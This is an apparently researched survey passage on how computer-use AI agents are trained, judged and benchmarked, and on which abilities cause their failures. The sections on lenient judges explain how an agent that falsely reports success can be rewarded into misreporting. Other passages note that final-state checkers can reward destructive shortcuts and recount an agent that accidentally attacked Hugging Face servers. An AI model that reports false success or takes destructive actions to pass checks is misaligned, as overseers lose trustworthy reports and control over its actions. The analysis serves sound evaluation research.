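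Adding a critic does not always help. GUI-Critic-R1, an earlier critic made for phone interfaces, lowered Gemini's success on the web tasks from 30.5% to 22.1%. If a critic rejects a correct action, the agent may replace it with a worse one. Lee and colleagues say earlier critics did poorly because they relied on the agent's description of a click instead of checking its position, and because they did not keep track of earlier steps.

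A critic that sees only screenshots also cannot check whether a file on disk is correct. In *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the verifier instead explores the computer to gather evidence, though it is used mainly for testing and training.

Reviewing every step also takes time. With Qwen as the agent, a step took 8.2 seconds on average without the critic, 11.5 with the running summary and 17.4 with both functions. At those speeds, the summary would add about 17 minutes to a 318-step task, and the full critic would add about 49.

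## Training agents on whole tasks

Training on single clicks can teach a model to click the cell beside "June", but not to answer the dialog that appears after Ctrl+S, because each training example ends with the click. When a model practises the whole task, its own mistakes change what it sees next. If it types into the wrong row, the next screenshot shows the error in the budget, and the model can learn to fix it. Reading, deciding and acting therefore improve together, as each adjusts to the others' errors.

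Training an agent on whole tasks makes it hard to tell whether its reasoning, perception or action control improved. In a single end-to-end model, largely the same parameters process the screenshot, produce the reasoning and output the coordinates, and every training update can change all of them. If the success rate rises from 54% to 62%, the agent may be misreading fewer numbers, clicking more accurately, or checking more often that the file was saved. Testing each ability before and after training would help separate these explanations, but most papers on whole-task training report only overall scores.

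### Imitating people and other models

Training usually starts with imitation. Given a recorded session with goal $g$, observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$, the model learns to minimise

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid g,\; o_1,\dots,o_t,\; a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}),$$

which falls as the model gives a higher probability to what the person did at each step.

Recordings show what people clicked but not why. For *Qwen-CUA* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, annotators carried out long tasks on personalised desktops, including work in specialised programs such as the 3D editor Blender. Another model then wrote reasoning for each step, based on the earlier steps, the current screenshot and the action the person took. A filter removed explanations that didn't fit the screen or the action. The remaining explanations may still be rationalisations, because the model was given each action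 before explaining it.

Recording people is expensive, so developers also collect runs from a stronger model and keep the successful ones. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,578 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way. But filtering by outcome is crude, because it keeps the clumsy steps in a successful run and discards a run that went wrong only at the last step.

Imitation also gives the model little practice with its own mistakes, since the recordings mostly show situations a competent user gets into. *EvoCUA* (2026), which learned from synthetic experience, reached 56.7% on *OSWorld*, a record for open models at the time. The paper attributes part of the remaining gap between it and closed models to the limits of learning from stored runs, and reports early signs that live practice would help.

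### Practice on thousands of machines

Reinforcement learning on whole tasks compares several attempts with each other, as it does for single clicks. Here each attempt is a complete run, and a program scores the final state of the machine. Each attempt needs its own virtual machine and can take many minutes. The *Qwen-CUA* developers had access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors, enough for tens of thousands of simulated desktops at once, and built about 40,000 tasks with automatic checks.

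Because a task teaches nothing if every attempt gets the same score, the developers tried each task eight times and kept it only if at least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed. If the agent's chance of success is $p$, a task passes this filter with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

That is 99% for a task the agent completes half the time, but only 8% for one it completes 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make occasional successes more frequent, but the agent can rarely learn this way from tasks it almost never completes. This is one reason to start with imitation.

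*Qwen-CUA* scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 73.3% for the earlier Qwen3.7. It is unclear how much of this gain came from reinforcement learning. The final round of training raised the score on a separate set of validation tasks from 0.734 to 0.770, but it followed several earlier rounds, each with new demonstrations and tasks. The developers warn against treating the progress between rounds as a controlled experiment.

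### One reward for hundreds of steps

The agent is scored only after the last step, and the usual methods assign every step in the run the same advantage. If an agent makes one decisive mistake in a 318-step expense claim, training makes the other 317 steps less likely too.

Over many runs, training should still favor good steps, because they occur more often in successful runs, but this can take a lot of runs. Suppose an agent reviews the finished claim in half of its runs, and that reviewing raises its success rate from 40% to 50%. The average reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation 0.497, so a successful run has an advantage of +1.11 and a failed one −0.90. Half of the runs with a review fail, and in those runs training discourages reviewing. The average advantage of a run with a review is 0.5 × 1.11 − 0.5 × 0.90 = +0.10. Individual advantages vary by about 1 around that average, so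 even after 100 such runs the average is only one standard error above zero. If reviewing helped half as much, it would take four times as many runs to reach the same point.

Partial credit makes the reward more informative. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, a project by Microsoft Research, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and others, give a run the reward

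$$r = \min\left\{1,\; V + \frac{0.1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\right\},$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the run passes check $i$, and $V$ is 1 only if it passes all $N$. An invalid command ends the run with a reward of −1.

If four runs at a task with 27 checks pass 26, 20, 14 and 8 of them, all four score zero without partial credit, and the agent learns nothing from them. With partial credit, the rewards are 0.096, 0.074, 0.052 and 0.030. These differences are tiny, but dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Removing partial credit lowered the average score on eight benchmarks from 53.4 to 51.2. Partial credit shows which runs got further but doesn't identify the steps responsible.

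An end reward can also teach habits that the developers didn't plan. During reinforcement learning, the smaller *CUA-Gym* model went from taking about one action per step to taking 1.4 to 1.9, and its runs became 33% to 45% shorter without losing performance. Wang, Lu and colleagues attribute this to the step limit, since runs that finished in time scored better than runs that were cut off. The model batched predictable sequences, such as opening the File menu and exporting a PDF, but not actions whose outcome it had to see before continuing.

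### From 3,578 demonstrations to 10,858 practice tasks

*CUA-Gym* is one of the more fully documented training recipes. Its main difficulty was getting enough tasks, because each one needs a matching instruction, starting state and checker. An expert needs hours to write all three by hand.

Wang, Lu and colleagues divided this work between two coding agents. For the June task, the first would build a budget with an empty June cell and a second copy with 4318.50 filled in. The second would write a checker after seeing the instruction and the machines holding the two budgets, but not the scripts that built them. If one agent did both jobs, its checker would tend to test how the finished copy was made instead of whether the task was done. A third agent sends the two back to work until the checker can distinguish the unfinished budget from the finished one. Several models then vote on the task's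 quality, and a strong agent attempts it to confirm that it is possible.

This produced 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, made up of 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation web applications that a program can reset. The models first imitated the 3,578 Claude runs, then practised on 10,858 of the tasks. The table also gives scores on WebArena, a benchmark that uses copies of websites not in the training set.

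| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before | OSWorld-Verified, after | WebArena, before | WebArena, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 54.5% | 62.1% | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 62.2% | 72.6% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

The smaller model scored about 53% after the imitation stage, so its gain came from reinforcement learning. It improved most on spreadsheets, tasks with several applications, and VS Code, but that doesn't show whether it got better at reading, planning or clicking. Each of the largest training runs was done only once, so some of the gain could be luck.

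Among training sets of 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, the largest gave the highest peak score. The paper also claims that a wider range of software brings gains that more data alone can't, but its experiment doesn't test this. With 3,000 demonstrations, going from 10 environments to 80 helped modestly, and doubling the demonstrations to 6,000 across the 80 environments helped much more. The experiment didn't include training on 6,000 demonstrations from the original 10 environments, which the claim needs as a comparison.

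Like the *OSWorld* scripts, the checkers test only the final state, so training can also reward an agent that reaches the right result through destructive actions, as Wang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Simulated computers

Practising on real systems is risky, and those systems are hard to reset. 机器之心's *「假电脑」教AI用电脑，出的题连GPT-6 Astra都做不对* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Microsoft and North Carolina project, describes a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent learning online accidentally attacked servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An earlier project, *Agent World Model* (2026), built 1,000 small environments out of code and databases for agents that use tools. Agents trained only in these environments improved on outside benchmarks.

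WildAWM, a new project, simulates whole personal computers. A coding agent invents a person with a job, contacts and ongoing business, plans that person's days, and fills the computer with the resulting messages, orders and files. Each day builds on the one before. The researchers generated 640 computer states this way. By the last simulated day, each computer held an average of about 172,000 database records and 50 local files.

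Every task requires the agent to use a graphical website, application tools and the command line. In one, an audio-visual technician needs a surge protector for an equipment rack. The agent has to:

1. confirm in a chat that the client approved the order;
2. write a script that compares an inventory, a parts list and a PDF specification;
3. choose between two products with identical specifications by looking at their photographs, and add the right one to the shopping cart;
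4. save a restocking note and message a colleague.

Wang, Wu and colleagues had agents attempt each draft task six times, three of them with hints. They accepted a task only if it met five conditions. The checking script, a language model and an agent inspecting the machine had to agree on whether each attempt succeeded. The script had to return a fail when no work had been done on the machine. At least one attempt had to succeed, and at least one attempt without hints had to fail. Finally, the inspecting agent had to keep its verdict after being told that the opposite was correct and asked to look again. According to 机器之心, 341 of 2,551 draft tasks passed.

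On a held-out set of just 33 tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed only about 60% and failed nine (27.3%) in all eight attempts.

Training used 100 demonstrations and 208 practice tasks. The average score on eight outside benchmarks rose from 42.8 to 53.4 for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, and from 21.8 to 30.0 for one with 4 billion. On OSWorld-Verified, the larger model's score rose from 33.2% to 49.2%. The agents could use code and tools, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the *CUA-Gym* table. On the much longer tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, the larger model's score rose from 13.2 to 21.7, but the smaller model's rose only from 0.9 to 1.0.

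Wang, Wu and colleagues also compared what imitation and reinforcement learning contributed to the larger model. Imitation taught it to combine interfaces, and the share of consecutive commands that switched interfaces rose from 18.4% to 24.7%. Reinforcement learning barely changed that share and mainly helped on long runs. Within 40 steps, the model solved 34.9% of tasks with imitation alone and 36.8% with both stages. Within 120 steps, the corresponding figures were about 45% and 54%. The extra successes could come from better planning, record-keeping or repair. Neither stage clearly helped on the hardest quarter of tasks.

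An agent trained with only one interface may use another at the wrong times. *Qwen-CUA* trained with a mouse and keyboard. When its developers added a command line on a benchmark of personal tasks, it took 23% fewer turns, but its score fell from 58.7 to 55.1.

Another project, Microsoft Research's *Echoverse*, aims for fewer and more faithful simulations, built around abilities that agents lack.

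### Learning a new program

An agent can't train on every program it will meet, and the programs it has trained on will change. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, first released in February 2026) reports that changing the software version, operating system or screen resolution cut an agent's success rate by up to 51% in relative terms. The paper's method, ACuRL, lets an agent adapt to a particular program without human demonstrations.

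The agent first explores the program and looks through sample documents. GPT-5 uses the resulting screenshots to write practice tasks, and the agent trains on these tasks in three rounds of 75 updates. After each round, GPT-5 writes 256 new tasks based on the agent's results. It replaces tasks the agent completes more than 70% of the time with harder ones, breaks tasks the agent completes less than 30% of the time into simpler skills, and writes variations of the tasks in between.

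The table gives success rates on existing benchmark tasks before and after an agent trained on that program alone.

| Program | Test tasks | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impress (slides) | 107 | 31.1% → 40.7% | 27.0% → 39.2% |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 107 | 6.5% → 9.0% | 15.3% → 24.2% |
| Writer (documents) | 83 | 15.7% → 22.5% | 18.9% → 30.1% |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 35.5% → 57.8% | 51.1% → 80.0% |
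| KAlgebra (mathematics) | 31 | 10.8% → 28.0% | 9.7% → 26.9% |
| Celestia (astronomy) | 33 | 17.2% → 24.2% | 10.1% → 18.2% |

The gains run from about 3 to 29 points. The largest is for Thunderbird, which has only 15 test tasks, so 29 points means about four more tasks completed per run. The results for Impress and Writer are more reliable. Both models are small and old, and after training they still failed most tasks on most of these programs.

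Writing new tasks for each round helped. On Impress, UI-TARS reached 40.7% with new tasks but only 32.6% when it kept practising on the first set, slightly below its score after one round. Learning one program mostly didn't harm performance on the others, though Qwen's success rate in Calc fell from 15.3% to 11.8% after it trained on Thunderbird. Its average over all six programs rose from 22.0% to 31.7% after it had learned five in turn.

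Xue, Liao and colleagues also examined which parameters had changed during training. About 80% stayed practically the same, and the rest were spread across the vision encoder, which processes the screenshot, and the language model. In the vision encoder, the first layer changed most, perhaps because unfamiliar software looks different. The encoder changes suggest that perception adapted, but they don't show how much this contributed to the higher scores. The language model also interprets what is on the screen, so changes there could reflect better reading of the screen as well as better planning.

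### When the judge is too lenient

ACuRL had no scripts to check its new tasks, so another model judged each run. Developers increasingly rely on such judges because scripts take work to write and can't check old recordings whose virtual machines no longer exist. ACuRL's judge compares the machine's state before and after the run and must cite evidence for each requirement. Its verdicts matched people's on 93.7% of 288 training runs.

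High agreement can be misleading when successes are rare. On older runs by OpenAI's o3, the same judge's verdicts matched those of the benchmark's scripts 89.4% of the time, but only 42.1% of the runs it would have rewarded were successes according to the scripts.

The broadest test of judges is *OSReward* (2026), by Sun, Cheng and colleagues. They had agents from four model families carry out tasks on Windows, Ubuntu, the web and phones. Three people independently labelled each run as a success or failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The test contains 1,019 labelled runs, 43% of them successful. A subset, OSReward-Hard, contains 284 difficult runs, most of which the labellers had disagreed on.

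Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested 27 models as judges. Each judge read the agent's reasoning and actions for the whole run but saw only the last five screenshots. The table shows some of the results, including those for OS-Shepherd, two judges that the team trained.

| Judge | Correct, all runs | Correct, hard runs | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
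| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8% | 59.5% | 81.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.0% | 31.4% | 97.7% | 2.5% |
| OS-Shepherd, 9 billion parameters | 86.1% | 60.2% | 66.3% | 57.6% |
| OS-Shepherd, 35 billion parameters | 85.6% | 62.7% | 68.6% | 60.1% |

On the hard runs, the 27 judges averaged 52% accuracy, and the best reached 69.7%. About 70% of these runs are failures, so a judge that rejected every run would be about as accurate as the best one. The last two columns are therefore more informative than overall accuracy.

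In two thirds of their mistakes, the judges accepted unfinished work. They seem to rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Changing which screenshots they saw moved accuracy by less than half a point, whereas removing the agent's reasoning and actions lowered it by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. They are therefore likely to pass an agent that fails but ends by announcing success.

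Training with such a judge can teach an agent to make false claims. Suppose an agent attempts the June task eight times. It saves the budget correctly twice, fails and reports the failure three times, and fails but reports success three times.

| Outcome | Runs | Advantage, accurate judge | Advantage, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget saved correctly | 2 | +1.73 | +0.77 |
| Failed, reported success | 3 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
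| Failed, admitted it | 3 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

If the lenient judge accepts all three false reports, it rewards them as much as the real successes. Training then makes false reports more likely and penalises honest reports of failure more than twice as heavily as it would with an accurate judge.

Flawed verdicts can also make training useless. When Wang, Wu and colleagues dropped the requirement that their three kinds of judge agree, a small model trained to imitate runs on the resulting tasks averaged 22.6% across four test sets, about the same as with no training. With all five conditions, including agreement, it averaged 31.9%.

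Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd on about 97,000 judgments that several strong judges had agreed on, then used reinforcement learning focused on false successes. The smaller version started from a Qwen model that caught 14.1% of the hard failures. After training, it caught 57.6%, but the share of real successes it accepted fell from 97.7% to 66.3%.

Its main advantage is cost. A modest training run with 51,200 judgments would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with the smaller OS-Shepherd. But it still accepts 42% of the hard failures, and its accuracy on labelled runs doesn't show how well an agent would learn from its judgments.

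## Which ability fails most: overall scores and studies of failures

Scores for whole tasks show how fast agents have improved since 2024. Studies of failed runs and experiments that repair one ability at a time help show which ability is weakest.

### From 12% to 90% on OSWorld

When Xie and colleagues released *OSWorld* in April 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%. The people were students new to the software, so an agent that beats them isn't necessarily better than an experienced user.

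| Date | System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the *OSWorld* paper | 12.2% |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 | 37% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% |
| August 2026 | Shizai Agent (实在Agent) | 90.2% |

The figure for Claude 3.7 comes from Xue and colleagues, and the figure for Opus 4.8 comes from *OSWorld 2.0*. Shizai Agent is a full agent system from a company in Zhejiang. 赵 (2026), in *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*, reported that it led both the overall ranking and the ranking of agent frameworks. The best single models scored about 86% at the time. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents work, notes that several developers report above-human scores on OSWorld-Verified.

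Score differences this close to the top are hard to interpret. Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 *OSWorld* runs scored as failures and found that ten (17.5%) were caused by faults in the benchmark. The agents in those runs failed more often than today's best agents do. Faulty tasks and scripts remain as agents improve, so they probably account for a larger share of the best agents' few failures.

High scores on *OSWorld* also don't guarantee similar results elsewhere, especially for smaller or open models.

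| Model | *OSWorld* | Another benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 75.7% on *OSWorld-Pro* |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 28.9% on *OSWorld-Pro* |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% on *OpenComputer* |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% on *OpenComputer* |
| Claude 3.7 | 37% | 10% on ScienceBoard, a set of scientific tasks |

*OSWorld-Pro*, a 2026 benchmark from NVIDIA, has longer tasks and more varied software than *OSWorld*. Opus 5 and MiniMax M3 are 8 points apart on *OSWorld* but 47 points apart on *OSWorld-Pro*. The table's results for the two small models come from *OpenComputer*, where GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of the tasks. Harder tasks account for some of each model's drop in score, but they can't explain why the gap between models grows so much. The weaker models may have learned the particular programs in *OSWorld* better than they learned to use computers in general.

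### Two kinds of score on OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026, the best agent on *OSWorld 2.0* was Claude Opus 4.8, which completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. In September, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which isn't comparable with the 20.6% completion rate. It also covers only the tasks that run without internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol is a closer comparison, with 65.7% on the same offline tasks.

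News coverage has confused partial scores with completion rates. In August, Cross (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* that Simular's agent Sai had scored 73%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.57%. Cross took this to mean that Sai could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human help. But Sol's score here is close to its partial score and three times the best completion rate from June, so both figures are almost certainly partial scores. An agent may earn 73% of the credit and still leave a mistake in most of its tasks.

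### Three ways to assign blame

Researchers have three main ways to study why runs fail. They can label the earliest decisive error in each run, label every error, or replace one ability with a perfect version and measure how many more tasks succeed.

These methods can attribute the same failure to different abilities. Suppose the agent in the June task copies the subtotal, 3,918.50, instead of the total. It then presses Ctrl+S, doesn't notice the dialog about the file format, and reports that it has finished. The budget on screen now has the wrong number, and the change hasn't been saved.

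- The earliest decisive error is the misread total, so the first method blames perception.
- The second method blames both perception and verification.
- With perfect reading, the agent would type the right number but still not save it, so the third method assigns perception no blame. With perfect verification, it would catch both mistakes and succeed, so all the blame goes to verification.

The same thing happens with percentages over many runs. Suppose an agent reads the screen correctly in 80% of tasks and plans correctly in 60%, independently, and needs both to succeed. It succeeds in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of tasks and fails in 52%. If reading always comes before planning, the three methods divide the failures like this:

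| Method | Failures blamed on reading | Failures blamed on planning |
|---|---|---|
| Label the earliest error | 38% | 62% |
| Label every error | 38% | 77% |
| Replace the ability with a perfect one | 23% | 62% |

The agent makes both mistakes in 8% of all tasks. The first method counts these tasks as reading failures, the second counts them twice, and the third doesn't count them at all, because fixing one ability isn't enough for the agent to complete them. A percentage of "planning failures" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which method produced it.

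### An audit of 150 failed runs

Dong and colleagues used the first method on 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, 57 from *OSWorld* and 93 from four web benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each labelled every run from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels, including all 74 runs that the models had labelled differently.

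The reviewers first decided whether each failure was real and found that 23 (15.3%) were not. In 16 runs the agent had done what the task asked, and in 7 the task was broken. On WebArena, for example, an agent correctly listed five recommended books, but the scoring script marked the answer wrong. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. Another five runs did not contain enough evidence to decide. The audit did not look for the opposite mistake, in which a benchmark accepts a failed run.

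That left 122 genuine failures.

| Group | Earliest decisive error | Runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Repeating an action that has no effect | 36 | 29.5% |
| | Stopping too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| | Missing or wrong check | 4 | 3.3% |
| Planning | Repeating a plan that doesn't work | 20 | 16.4% |
| | Breaking a requirement | 18 | 14.8% |
| | Relying on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 | 4.1% |
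| Execution | Wrong coordinates or control | 9 | 7.4% |
| | Invalid tool command | 6 | 4.9% |
| | Losing information found earlier | 2 | 1.6% |
| Other or ambiguous | | 14 | 11.5% |

Verification accounts for 39.3%, planning for 35.2% and execution for 13.9%. With samples this small, verification's lead over planning (48 runs to 43) could easily be due to chance.

It also depends on how repeated actions are classified. In 56 of the 122 failures, the agent repeated itself. Dong and colleagues count this as a planning failure if the agent can't think of another approach, and as a verification failure if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its action had no effect. In one run, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". They classed this as a verification failure, but the agent may have seen the message and had no better idea. If all 56 repetitions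 counted as planning failures, planning would account for 65% of the failures and verification for 10%. If they all counted as verification failures, the shares would be 19% and 56%. Execution would stay at 14% either way. It is the smallest of the three groups except when all the repetitions count as planning failures, so its rank is much more certain than the order of the other two.

The nine types of error in the table don't include misreading a value. Copying the subtotal by mistake wouldn't clearly fit any of them, so the audit can't show whether misreading causes more or fewer failures than poor planning.

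### Two further counts

Xue and colleagues also assigned one root cause to each failure of their best agent, apparently Qwen3-VL-8B after it had learned five programs in turn. The agent's success rates imply about 270 failures in one pass through the 376 test tasks, and the published percentages fit that number.

| Root cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Poor planning or not knowing the program | 37.0% |
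| Stopping too early | 30.4% |
| Misidentifying or mislocating an element | 11.9% |
| Repeating an action without effect | 11.5% |
| Misunderstanding the task | 7.0% |
| Other | 2.2% |

These results are similar to the audit's, even though the agents and most of the tasks were different. If early stopping and repetition count as verification, verification accounts for 42% here and 39% in the audit. Planning and misunderstood tasks together account for 44% here and 35% in the audit. Grounding accounts for 12% here, compared with 14% for all execution errors in the audit.

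The main difference is how the agents failed to verify. The small Qwen model usually stopped too soon, while the agents in the audit usually kept going without effect. Fixing one of these habits could make the other worse. An agent that has learned to keep trying will stop early less often, but may more often click a button that doesn't work.

In *OSReward*, by Sun, Cheng and colleagues, annotators tagged each failed run with every kind of error they found, out of four: reasoning and planning, action, perception, and memory. They tagged reasoning and planning errors in 86% of the failures.

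The other abilities may have contributed to more than the remaining 14% of failures, because a run counted in this figure can also have a perception or action tag. A tag also doesn't show that the error decided the outcome. The four categories don't include verification, so an agent that stopped too early probably received the reasoning tag. Planning and verification together make up 75% of the failures in the audit and 86% in Xue and colleagues' analysis, so the three studies' findings differ less than their headline numbers do.

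The failed runs in *OSReward* were also much longer than the successful ones, possibly because long tasks are harder or because agents that get stuck keep going until they run out of steps.

### Which actions make progress

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures progress at every step instead of looking for the cause of a failure. It divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which the agent can attempt only after completing the previous one. Annotators spent more than 5,000 hours on a set of recorded runs, labelling which subgoal each step was aimed at and whether the step made progress. GPT-5.6 Sol then judged the runs of 14 models. Its judgments of completed subgoals matched people's 94.1% of the time.

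The table shows how often a step with each type of action made progress towards a feasible subgoal.

| Model | Click | Drag or move | Keyboard | Scroll | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 93.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 84.1% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.0% | 44.9% | 93.0% | 91.1% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
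| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% | 48.1% | 39.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 28.9% |

The leading models' clicks usually make progress, but their drags do so less often. Opus 4.8 was much better at dragging than Opus 4.7, but its task completion rate was only one percentage point higher, so dragging was evidently not what held Opus 4.7 back. Clicking is still a problem for weaker models like MiniMax M3, which often missed basic targets such as the button that closes a window.

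A step can be executed correctly and still make no progress. Software delivers keystrokes reliably, yet a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's keyboard steps made no progress. Some were probably correct keystrokes in the wrong place or for the wrong purpose, and others may have been harmless checks. The judge is also less reliable at assessing whether a step made progress than whether a subgoal was completed. It scored 74.7 on a measure of agreement about step progress, compared with 94.1 for human reviewers.

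In these runs, the agents also had trouble deciding when to give up. Some subgoals were impossible, such as choosing a menu option that didn't exist. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each, Sonnet 5 spent 39.8 and MiniMax M3 spent 80.7. Even Opus 5 once took 59 steps in a row that had nothing to do with its goal. The actions themselves worked, so these were failures of planning and verification.

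Unfamiliar desktops caused some models more trouble than complex tasks did. Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks that required at least four applications, but 68.4% of the tasks on unusual versions of Linux or unusual graphical interfaces. Sonnet 5 completed 81.7% and 60.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the unusual desktops, with 70.6% and 78.5%. The two Claude models could evidently coordinate several programs, so at least some of their failures on unusual desktops may come from misunderstanding what was on the screen or not knowing how the system worked.

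### Matching a request to the right item

*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports a kind of error that can't be attributed to reading or planning alone. Its agents work for someone whose smart glasses record what they see. A user preparing a snack might ask for more of the tortillas on the counter, and the agent must find that product on an imitation Amazon. Other tasks involve finding tutorials on an imitation YouTube or saving places on an imitation Google Maps.

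Six models also did the same 200 tasks as ordinary computer use, with the complete request written out. They succeeded 86.1% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% when they had to follow the video as it happened.

GPT-6 Luna labelled each failure by four of the models according to the earliest error that contributed to it and that the agent never corrected. People labelled the cases it couldn't. In ordinary computer use, 74 of the 82 labelled failures (90.2%) were "linking" errors, in which the agent chose an item that conflicted with the request or rejected one that fitted it.

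Two weaker models, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-27B, made 67 of these 74 errors. The other two, GPT-6.1 Terra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had only 13 labelled failures between them, 7 of which were linking errors, and that sample is too small to support any conclusion. The benchmark also made misclicks and errors from blurred text unlikely, because the agents received an accessibility tree with the screenshot and could choose elements by number.

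With live video, linking errors fell to 43% of the failures. In another 35%, the agent guessed which object the user meant or kept following a request that had since changed. Sometimes it found the right new product but left the old one in the cart. Errors in carrying out or checking the changes accounted for 9%.

To choose the right tortillas, an agent has to read the package size, remember what the user asked for, and judge whether the two match. If it chooses a package of eight when the user wanted ten, the log may not show which step failed.

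### Replacing one ability at a time

Replacing an ability avoids arguments about how to label failures, because the effect is measured by the change in success rate. Several experiments described in earlier sections do this, at least approximately.

| Ability replaced | Agent | Success before | Success after | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating elements, done by people | SeeAct with GPT-4V, 2024 | 37.8% | 51.1% | 21% |
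| Knowing the menus, given as written directions | GPT-5.4 | 59.7% | 60.2% | 1% |
| Planning, improved with a stronger model's criticism | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 69% | 18% |
| Working out the request from video, given as text | Six models in *EgoUseBench* | 63.4% | 86.1% | 62% |
| Reading the screen, avoided by opening files with code | Best models in Artificial Analysis' office study | 98% | About 100% | Nearly all |

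These percentages can't rank the abilities, because each experiment used tasks on which the ability it tested was likely to matter. The replacements also differ in quality. People found elements almost perfectly for SeeAct, but many of Gemini's revised plans were still wrong. In the office study, code replaced clicking as well as reading, though clicking errors had barely lowered the best models' scores.

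Verification is harder to replace, because even perfect error detection wouldn't ensure that an agent recovers from its mistakes. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, even agents that had the exact location of their error usually failed to recover.

### When seeing and timing matter more

The office study is the strongest evidence that planning and verification are not always the weakest abilities. Misreading accounted for most of the few points lost, but the tasks required little planning or memory.

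Some short tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* are a different kind of counterexample. They are easy for people but hard for agents, and they require following a moving screen or checking edited media by eye. The table counts a task as hard for agents if five models earned an average partial score below 0.3.

| Time a skilled person needs | Share of tasks hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
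| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

The 44.4% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The five models averaged only about 0.37 on the whole benchmark, and two of them scored about 0.22, so a task could be rated "hard" even if its score was close to average, or just because the weaker models failed it. The group may also be very small. Its published shares of 11.1% easy, 44.4% medium and 44.4% hard match 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, so it could contain as few as nine tasks, four of them hard.

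Yu Su, a computer scientist at Ohio State University who worked on SeeAct and the continual-learning study by Xue and colleagues, has compared computer use with Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well at checkers and intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Similarly, language models could write good programs but struggled with menus and buttons that people use without thinking.

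The comparison fitted agents well in 2024, when GPT-4V could describe what to click but often couldn't click in the right place. Today's best agents find most small targets, so the paradox no longer applies to static buttons and menus, but it still applies to moving targets, drawn lines and exact shapes.

In the table, agents fail most often on the tasks that take people longest. The paradox is a poor guide to these tasks because it implies that agents should do relatively well on work people find hard, and people also find it tedious to keep forty receipts in order. Length alone doesn't explain the results either. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that the trend found in software engineering, where success depends largely on how long a task takes people, applies only partly to computer use.

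### Do three abilities cover the failures?

Separating planning, screen understanding and interaction with software is useful in practice because they have improved through different changes, such as larger images for reading and labelled elements for clicking. A developer whose agent misses buttons needs different training data from one whose agent omits the step of saving.

However, the division doesn't have a natural place for memory or verification. The definitions in the three studies that classify failures would put errors in the June task in roughly these categories:

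| Error | Dong and colleagues | *OSReward* | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks the cell above June | Execution | Action or perception | Visual grounding |
| Copies the subtotal | No clear category | Perception | Visual grounding, if anything |
| Forgets the total before typing it | Execution | Memory | Other |
| Reports success without seeing the dialog | Verification | Probably reasoning and planning | Premature termination |

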